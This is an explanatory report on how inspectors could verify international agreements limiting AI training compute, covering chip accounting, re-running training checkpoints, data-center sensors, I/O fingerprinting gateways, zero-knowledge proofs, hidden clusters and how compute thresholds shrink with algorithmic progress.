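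Koopmanschap and Barten also have a fallback for monitored facilities. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is doing, they can cut its power and confirm that it stays off. This settles 1A, 1B and 2A, since a cluster without power has no uses to report, but it also stops all the lawful work. Inspectors cannot switch off a cluster that nobody has found, which is one reason Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

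*Correct and Complete Declarations* sorts the measures in eight existing proposals, including the one from Baker and colleagues, into 15 kinds for preventing escape, 11 for preventing acquisition and 8 for detecting hidden capacity. The count is crude because one good measure may be worth several weak ones, but the proposals focus more on facilities the verifier already knows about, much as nuclear safeguards did before 1991.

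### How far are chips like uranium?

The nuclear analogy works fairly well for locating chips but much worse for determining what they have been used for.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, so their accounts almost never balance exactly. Chips are separate manufactured objects, and each can carry a unique identifier. In the system Baker sketched, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the state's list and ask to see those chips. If a site should have 10,000 chips and has 9,990, measurement error can't explain the missing ten.

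Chip production is also more concentrated. Uranium mines and processing plants are relatively spread out, while a handful of companies control the essential steps in making advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. They judge that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. This is reasonable, but the negotiators who designed safeguards made a similar judgment about the nuclear fuel cycle, which was true at the time and became less true later.

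Nuclear technology and AI chips both have many lawful uses, so a verifier can't treat possession as proof of a violation. Operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapons material, but the uranium they produce will be measurably different. Training a forbidden model doesn't change the chip, so the verifier needs some access to the code, the data or the model to tell lawful work from unlawful work. Baker found nothing similar in nuclear arms control.

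Environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, has no obvious counterpart either. Baker describes how the IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. AI chips leave no such traces, so an inspector who arrives a month after the chips have been removed has nothing to sample. The chips do give off heat while they run, but so does plenty of other equipment.

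This also makes past activity much harder to investigate. In North Korea and South Africa, inspectors could check past production against the waste it had left behind. A finished training run leaves no such waste, only a model, if the owner keeps it, and perhaps logs and electricity bills, mostly held by the owner or its government. To find out what a cluster did last year, a verifier needs to have been recording its activity at the time.

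The model itself is also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 14 copies would fit on a 2-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. Inspectors who find undeclared plutonium can put it under seal, but if they find a hidden cluster after it has finished training, the model may already be in another country, and shutting down the cluster won't recover it. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs, but a state would have no comparable way to prove that it had deleted a forbidden model.

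For this reason, it would be hopeless to ask for a complete and verifiable list of every copy of every model. Baker and colleagues account for the chips instead. Whoever copies a model still needs thousands of chips to run it on a large scale, and the verifier can look for those. But Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale, and accounting for large clusters would then miss it. They suggest that security features in the chips might help, for instance by keeping a model encrypted so that only other approved chips can read it. That would protect a model trained on such chips, but not one trained elsewhere.

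### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

Parts of the IAEA analogy can be useful for AI governance even if the analogy fails as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, leaving aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She rates them by how technically difficult they are, how much international cooperation they need, who would be willing to use them and how soon they could be ready. She works out three of them in more detail.

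She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. Twice a day, IAEA software gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts on nuclear subjects, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could follow model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Researchers could build it without government permission.

This can test completeness because it starts from information outside the declaration, like the auditor who starts on the factory floor. A report of a large chip shipment to a company with no declared cluster would be a lead. But Krawec expects the coverage to be "unavoidably incomplete", so the absence of such a report would be weak evidence that the declaration is complete.

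Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating. Some states send the IAEA more trade data than they have to, or send it more often. AI companies already publish some information about new models and could add summaries of the compute they used, or the results of outside audits. A party hiding a cluster won't volunteer it, but reporting more detail gives a dishonest party more chances to make a revealing mistake. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA it had bought a mineral called barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria was answering the IAEA's questions, but other records can also contradict what a state reports voluntarily.

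Krawec gives her lowest rating to the itemized inventory, the tool that an AI agreement would need most. Nuclear facilities must submit an itemized list of all the material they hold, which the IAEA uses in its material balance. The AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of a data center's chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The rating is low because no international body has the power to demand such a list, though writing one is not especially hard. Without an inventory, a verifier has no declaration to test for correctness or completeness, and must rely on what companies publish and outsiders notice.

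An inventory would also be insufficient on its own. A perfect inventory of site seven would show that all 12,000 chips were present and correctly labeled, but not that half of them were running the second job.

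## How can inspectors check what a declared data center was used for?

Suppose inspectors have counted the 12,000 chips at site seven, and the state says that half of them spent three months on one job. Inspectors must check whether that job happened as described (subgoal 1A) and whether the site ran any other large job that the state left out (subgoal 2A).

Inspectors can check the description of a declared job by repeating part of the work, but this won't reveal jobs that were left out of the declaration. To detect those, they need a measure of everything the chips did or a record of everything that left the building.

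### Repeating part of a training run

The idea of checking compliance with rules on AI training by repeating parts of the training goes back to Shavit (2023), who drew on a technique called proof-of-learning from Jia and colleagues (2021). Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, and they periodically save a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the training code and the next stretch of data can work out roughly what the next checkpoint should be.

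In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the check goes like this:

1. The owner declares the training code, the data and the checkpoints, without knowing which parts the verifier will test.
2. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
3. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint onto a trusted cluster and runs the declared code on the declared data up to the point where the owner saved the later one.
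4. It compares its own weights with the declared ones. If they are approximately the same, that stretch of the run passes.

A trusted cluster is a small set of computers that the verifier supplies, guards and operates, while the owner supervises and controls what information leaves. It is the main way to protect trade secrets, because the owner's code, data and weights go into the cluster but little more than a pass or fail result leaves it.

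The verifier doesn't have to repeat much. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the arithmetic. If a share p of the pieces is false, the chance that n random checks hit at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the pieces are false, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the cluster did, so dividing the work into smaller pieces reduces the share that inspectors have to check. Three hundred checks cover 30 percent of a record with 1,000 pieces, but only 0.03 percent of a record with a million.

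This arithmetic assumes that a check exposes any false piece it lands on, which is the doubtful part. Choi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two things a verifier has to show. Running the declared work must really produce the declared results, and nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without doing that work. Re-running tests only the first. To establish the second, Baker and colleagues collect a list of extra conditions that a genuine record should meet:

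- The starting weights and the order of the data are random in a way the verifier can confirm.
- Each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the data it saw most recently.
- The weights do not jump abruptly between checkpoints.
- The model improves over the run at about the rate that other models have.

Some of these tests take little enough compute to apply to every stretch of the run, which helps if only a few stretches are false. But nobody knows which conditions would be enough, and researchers have tried the tests only in limited experiments. The random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data, because that data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

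The same approach works for other kinds of reported work. If the state says a site answered customers' questions, the verifier can re-run a random sample of them. To check that site four runs weather forecasts, the verifier can repeat the simulation between two saved snapshots. Alternatively, the owner could move the forecasts to ordinary processors and leave the AI chips for work that is easier to check.

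### When the same calculation gives a different answer

An honest owner can fail a check in which inspectors re-run a declared computation, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips are handling at once.

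The verifier can tolerate small differences and look for large ones. In some of the training experiments by Choi and colleagues, the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. But this tolerance also lets the owner vary its outputs slightly without failing the check, and such variations could carry information out of the building.

The alternative is to make the calculation repeat exactly. Cankaya argues that the owner must then avoid a few kinds of arithmetic whose order varies randomly, and record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes while a model is answering questions. With this information, a verifier can reproduce the original rounding in software, even on a different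 type of chip.

Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator that is not yet efficient. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large commercial model give repeatable answers, supposedly with little loss of speed. Both results are for models that have already been trained, so they help more with checking answers to customers than with checking a training run.

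### Taps, sensors and logs

In a re-run, the verifier works from records the owner supplied. Instruments in the data center can provide evidence that does not come from the owner. Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of instrument.

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between parts of a cluster, so the verifier can compare it with what the declared work should have produced. A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but it would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary connections, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. Taps between servers are more practical, though they miss data that stays inside a server. Traffic between servers could still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap can keep only a random sample. The verifier then has to establish that the sample is consistent with the declared code and nothing else, a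 step that Baker and colleagues describe as unsolved.

Power sensors are simpler and can be added to existing equipment. They show when a chip is in use and how heavily, but not what it is calculating, so they are mainly useful for measuring total computation. A few standard meters could cover a whole data center. Measuring each chip separately would be more accurate, but covering all the world's AI chips would take millions of sensors.

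The chips could also keep their own logs. A chip would issue a signed certificate for each job, identifying the code and data that produced the result. A counter on the chip could record how many certificates it has issued, so inspectors could tell if the owner withheld one. On-chip logs are the only one of the three instruments that could directly describe every job. The logs are reliable only if the chip can't run without the approved system software, a feature known as secure boot.

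Many chips already have some form of secure boot, but its record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such security features on its own chips and AMD's. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state may also refuse to believe logs from chips that its rival designed or made, however well the security works. Baker and colleagues therefore consider taps and sensors more promising for chips already in use.

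### Accounting for every chip-hour

In practice, the verifier has to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work needed, and the estimate can be far off. The previous examples of compute accounting left out this step, as if the verifier could read chip-hours off the declaration.

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips that is available for 30 days:

10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours.

The verifier has confirmed, by re-running samples, that the declared jobs took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To convert this into chip-hours it has to know the chips' utilization, the share of their theoretical top speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the top speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and utilization is 40 percent. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and the declared jobs explain

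9.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 6.6 million chip-hours.

That leaves 0.6 million chip-hours, as much as 833 chips would provide over the month. If the chips spent this time on something the owner did not declare, they could have performed

0.6 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Whether the gap is large enough to matter depends on the compute threshold. The gap by itself is not evidence of cheating, because chips break down and sit idle between jobs. Inspectors can use power meters to check for idle time. If the meters show that the chips were idle for 0.4 million of the missing hours, only 0.2 million remain unexplained, enough for 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

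The utilization figure is harder to settle. In the table below, the declared work is always the same 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| True utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | FLOP they could perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.6 million | 0.6 million | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| 45% | 5.9 million | 1.3 million | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 5.3 million | 1.9 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

If the chips are more efficient than the verifier believes, they finish the declared work sooner, which leaves more time for other work, and they do that work faster too. A verifier who assumes 40 percent efficiency when the true figure is 50 percent underestimates the gap by a factor of four.

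Errors of this size are plausible. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, hardware and software. The range is narrower once the verifier knows what the job was, and developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training, but substantial uncertainty may remain.

If the verifier assumed high utilization to be safe, an honest owner whose engineers manage only 40 percent would unfairly have to explain 1.9 million chip-hours instead of 0.6 million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier use the best utilization achievable in practice and help owners reach it, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this help would be a political problem between rival states, because it would improve the other side's AI engineering.

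Inspectors could also use two methods that rely more on sensors. One estimates how many operations a chip has performed by multiplying the energy it has used by the number of operations it gets from each unit of energy. That number varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chip has to fetch and the temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A chip may also repeat calculations during training because that is quicker than retrieving the saved results, so it performs more operations than the job requires. The other method compares the chip's power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Inspectors have to run similar work on similar chips, or model it in detail, to know what pattern to expect.

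Compute accounting depends on re-running and also supports it, because good accounts show that the owner had little spare computing power to fabricate a training record.

Still, any method that measures chips from the outside will leave some compute unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues conclude that such methods suit agreements that would still work if a small share of compute went undeclared. Even a small share will become harder to tolerate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and the same percentage of a larger cluster is more compute.

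### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Undeclared work is much less useful if its results can't leave the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording all data that enters and leaves a data center, in a form a verifier can check later without reading the data.

The method depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can work out the data from its hash. If the verifier holds a hash, the owner can't later pass off a different version of the data as the original.

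Under the proposal, every cable that carries information between the chips and the outside world would pass through a Secure Gateway Device. The gateway overwrites technical details that could carry a hidden message and releases the data on a fixed schedule, so that its timing can't carry one either. It then hashes the contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data.

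Months later, the verifier can choose a hash and ask the owner to show what data produced it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of data with one token (a word or part of a word) per packet, and a model has answered one question in 120 tokens and the next in 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The owner sends both questions and answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the model, assembles the same 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the original, the cluster must have sent out exactly what the owner says it did.

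This method checks completeness better than re-running does, because the hashes cover everything that crossed the boundary, whether or not the owner declared it. A random sample of them can therefore reveal a job missing from the owner's list.

The owner also needs to know that the verifier isn't using the gateway to steal the owner's secrets. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. If a hash covers only a very short message, the verifier could hash every likely word and look for a match, so each hash should cover more text, for example ten tokens or a hundred packets.

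#### What the estimates and simulation showed

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the cost for a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They made deliberately wasteful assumptions, such as sending every token in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing data | 40 gigabytes per second |
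| Data the owner stores per year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hashes the verifier stores per year | 200 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the owner's data | About €22.5 million |

By one estimate, the drives would cost less than 1 percent as much as the data center, and better data management could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Storage is therefore unlikely to make the idea impractical.

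The team has not built the gateway, so the estimates don't show that it works. The team ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the traffic in the example. Specialized hardware would be much faster, and other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits per second. The team expects a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, and accepts that the design still needs testing in practice and by people who try to break it.

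A faster device would not remove the proposal's other limits. It assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which guards and sensors would have to ensure. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centers that serve models to customers, not for training runs. It also does not directly reveal what happens inside, so a cluster could do undeclared work and send out only a tiny result. The team therefore recommends combining the gateway with checks on how much the chips were used. They identify slight variations in a model's answers as by far the largest remaining way to smuggle information out, which is one reason exact repetition matters.

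### Checking evidence without a chip both sides trust

The gateway produces hashes, but someone still has to compare them with the owner's data and re-run the work. The United States and China, for example, would not trust each other's computers to do this. Cankaya's working draft, which covers only data centers the verifier already knows about, is largely an attempt to solve this problem.

Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both rely on, and have failed with all but the simplest chips. A manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

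The owner's government, the verifier and a third party would each install its own small cluster in a sealed area inside the data center. Each cluster would use different hardware and software from the others. When the verifier challenges a hash, the owner sends the same data to all three clusters. Each cluster checks that the data matches the hash, re-runs the work, and tests it against the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Optical splitters let the parties compare the three verdicts, and nothing leaves the area unless the verdicts agree. Inspectors from both sides would have to approve only simple parts such as the splitters.

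The verifier can redo a declared calculation on fast AI chips that it does not trust. It gives the chip the inputs but not the answer that the owner declared, so the chip can't repeat that answer. A much simpler device, which the verifier does trust, then compares the two answers.

A check can go wrong in three ways, and Cankaya treats them differently:

- If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check.
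- If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the owner may have lied, or there may be a technical fault. Someone has to investigate.
- If the three clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the area, and the disagreement itself needs investigation.

The last two cases could cause political trouble. Such a system might screen millions of jobs a day, so some faults are certain. The checks won't deter cheating if a state can blame every mismatch on a fault, and the agreement will collapse if its rival treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and to learn from tests what ordinary faults look like, but leaves the investigation procedure for others to design.

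As long as the owner has to keep the data, inspectors can return to old records with better software to examine what the cluster did. This partly makes up for the lack of physical traces, but only for work done after the gateway was in place.

#### Proofs instead of sealed rooms

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed area. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can convince the verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. The verifier's computers would never handle the owner's secrets.

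These proofs take a lot of computing. In the best example Cankaya cites, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took a single Nvidia A100 chip 803 seconds, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. Sampling makes this more manageable because only some requests need proofs. A fleet of 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the fleet's requests broke the rules.

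Cankaya assumes that the fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.028 percent is almost 5 million a day. That number could be acceptable for an agreement about mass use of a model, but not for one meant to stop a few people from getting help with a weapon.

### What has been built

According to both Cankaya and Baker et al., most of the parts have some precedent, but neither source describes a complete working system.

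| Part | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Re-running samples of training | Limited experiments |
| Exact repetition of a model's answers | Proof of concept on a small model |
| Network taps | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt |
| Gateway | Software simulation |
| On-chip certificates | A limited open-source version |
| Accounting from power readings | Meters exist, but the method for converting readings into operations is incomplete |
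| Sealed area with three clusters | A design, with simpler precedents in nuclear warhead inspection |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on a model with 13 billion parameters |

Stock exchanges already use taps to catch traders who hide their behavior, but a state could put far more effort into deception than a trader could. Taps for training runs are further off because data moves much faster between chips in a training cluster than between a cluster and its customers.

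Researchers are also testing a check on memory. The verifier fills a machine's entire memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it under a time limit. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for anything else, such as an undeclared model. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has published early experiments on this method. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, during which the chips could do no other work.

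Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until much more research and testing is done. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely more on staff interviews and whistleblowers, which need less preparation.

### Clusters hidden inside known buildings

All of these methods start from the chips inspectors know about. At site nine, the state kept 6,000 extra chips behind a door marked "storage". The records for the declared chips could account for every hour of their use without revealing the extra ones.

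The IAEA compares a nuclear facility with its declared design and visits during construction to make sure that nobody adds secret rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose the same checks for data centers. This would add visits during construction to the chip counts and floor-plan comparisons in Baker's earlier review.

A count is accurate only on the day inspectors make it. Cameras can show whether anyone moves or alters chips between visits. Data centers already have many security cameras, but the agreement would need tamper-evident ones. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors could review the recordings on site, as the IAEA does with some of its cameras, instead of receiving them over the internet.

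Inspectors can also check electricity use. If each hidden chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the chips in the storage room at site nine need 8.4 megawatts. Inspectors can compare the building's total supply with the needs of the declared equipment, and look for power cables or generators that bypass the meters. They can also estimate power use from the cooling system, since nearly all of the electricity turns into heat.

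Baker and colleagues classify floor-plan checks and cameras as supplements, because each has a narrow purpose or a determined state could get around it. But a state would have to get around several at once, and each attempt would require more builders, electricians and guards to know about a hidden room. Inspectors can check a building best if they watch its construction. But most of the data centers in a first agreement would already be built, so inspectors would have to rely on the owner's plans and whatever they could measure themselves.

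## How much undeclared compute would matter?

The 6,000 chips behind the storage door at site nine would matter under every proposal discussed below, but half a dozen chips in a university basement would hardly justify a search. A claim that a declaration is complete therefore needs to state the size of cluster it rules out, as in "no undeclared cluster of more than 1,000 H100s". A lower threshold makes the claim more useful but harder to support.

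### The nuclear answer

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. The figures allow for material lost in processing. Inspectors plan their work at a facility so that they can conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity or more during an accounting period.

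The IAEA's significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material that inspectors are expected to notice, is partly a convention, shaped by politics and budgets as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, Moore estimates, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent, and the agency is already short of money.

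AI has no agreed equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium treated as enough for a bomb. That amount will still be enough in ten years, whereas what a cluster can train depends on how long it runs. No one has established how many FLOP make a model dangerous, and Baker and colleagues warn that a rule such as "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may not fully capture the aim of preventing harmful capabilities. The right figure also changes, and one set for AI might be out of date within a year, whereas the IAEA's uranium figures date from 1980.

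### From chips to FLOP

To find the size of cluster that could break a limit in FLOP, use the earlier formula for a training run, with each chip's actual speed written as its peak speed times its utilization:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds.

Take the same round numbers as before, a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100 and 40 percent utilization. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 H100s perform

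10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 289 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. In about three months, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's training required. A cluster of 10,000 could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

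### What the proposed limits imply

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both chose 10²⁷.

| Proposal | Training banned above | H100s that reach this in 90 days | H100s that reach this in a year |
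|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The strictest ban sets a limit a thousand times lower than the loosest, so inspectors would have to find clusters a thousand times smaller. Under either of the two lower limits, they would have to find clusters well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect physical detection to become much harder.

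The last column assumes that a hidden cluster could run for a year before anyone noticed. If it could run for two, half as many chips could do the same amount of computation. The parties therefore need to decide both a limit in FLOP and how quickly they must find a violation before they can work out how small a cluster they need to be able to detect.

Two of the proposals also limit cluster speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰, or about 100,000. Under the first proposal, the speed limit matters more to inspectors than the training limit, because a cluster becomes illegal above 10,000 chips, far fewer than the 80,000 it would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

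Both proposals require a license for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s in the first and 1,000 in the second. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything larger than 16. These lower thresholds determine what a state has to declare, so under Scher and colleagues' proposal a declaration that omits a cluster of 17 H100s is incomplete. But those 17 chips would take more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier could reasonably tolerate missing one such cluster, but not twenty such clusters with the same owner.

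The compute thresholds in existing laws determine which developers have extra duties, not how much hidden compute a rival state could accept. Rahman notes that the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while a California law on transparency and incident reporting starts at 10²⁶.

### How fast the figure falls

If the danger lies in a particular capability, training will eventually become efficient enough to produce it with less compute than any fixed limit allows, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

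Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found improvement of 2 to 6 times a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. However, the estimate most relevant to that paper concerns running models, not training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models that catch up with an earlier frontier. That estimate includes post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run.

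*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, though the team considers this method quite unreliable. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times a year and an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author adds that the guess might change from day to day.

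The data are poor because developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get near-perfect scores on the tests researchers use to compare them. The estimates also count different things. According to Epoch AI, much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, including data generated by other models.

The disagreement has large practical consequences. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The number of H100s that could train it in 90 days would fall as follows:

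| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 50 times | 3,200 | 64 | 1 |

The fast rate may not last for two years, and the single chip shouldn't be taken literally. But an inspectorate that could reliably find clusters of 1,000 H100s would be adequate for only about 20 months at the slow rate, six months at the middle rate and less than four months at the fast rate.

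Small clusters might benefit less from this algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations and found that most of the gains appeared only in larger training runs. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate was 22,000-fold.

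This offers limited reassurance because the experiments were very small. Epoch AI reports that they stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about 40 minutes at the utilization assumed above. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in a month, the results imply a gain of more than 20,000-fold. If the extrapolation is right, every cluster in the first table is large enough to get most of the benefit.

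An agreement that counts compute in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, but as chips improve, the same computing power will fit into a smaller building. Baker and colleagues avoid defining "large-scale" by the current leading chips because today's industrial hardware may be consumer hardware in a few years.

Whether the amount of undeclared compute that would matter falls over time depends on what the agreement is for. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a state mainly fears that a rival will overtake it, a hidden cluster of fixed size becomes less worrying as the frontier advances. Baker and colleagues chose their definition partly to follow the frontier, and suggest that an agreement might cover only clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. If the state fears that anyone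 will acquire a certain capability, the leaders' advantage makes no difference. An agreement that halted progress at the frontier would also stop hidden clusters from falling behind.

Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent any given capability indefinitely. They think it could instead give states time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. States could buy more time by restricting chip production, and perhaps also expensive experiments on algorithms, but this would be costly.

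### Training across several sites

A state could split its hidden chips among several sites. Developers normally keep the chips for a training run together because the chips exchange data constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods often make the exchanges between groups 500 times less intensive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

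According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it is unclear whether training across distant sites can keep up with the frontier. The latest modeling, by Rahman, suggests that many small sites together could exceed limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, losing more efficiency as the number of sites rises. The simulation extrapolates beyond published experiments, although Rahman describes its assumptions as generally pessimistic about performance at larger scales.

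Spreading a violation across smaller sites is less efficient, so it takes more chips in total. The smaller sites are harder to find by looking for buildings, but the extra chips leave a larger gap in any chip count. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and examining financial records. The registration rules should cover a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### Running a model instead of training one

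A state may be able to do harm with a model that already exists, and limits on training compute are little help in estimating how many chips that would take. Cankaya and colleagues assumed a rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip for their gateway. At that rate, 100 chips would produce 200,000 tokens a second, but they would need 289 days to violate even the strictest of the four training bans.

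How much undeclared compute would matter depends on the harm. A large disinformation or hacking campaign would presumably need many chips, so a limit on cluster size could still catch it. Helping a small group build a weapon might take so few chips that no practical limit would catch it.

Running a model of a given ability also takes less compute over time. Tadepalli cites an estimate, inferred from the prices of openly available models, that the compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about three each year. A hidden cluster could therefore do roughly three times as much of this work each year as the year before, without adding chips.

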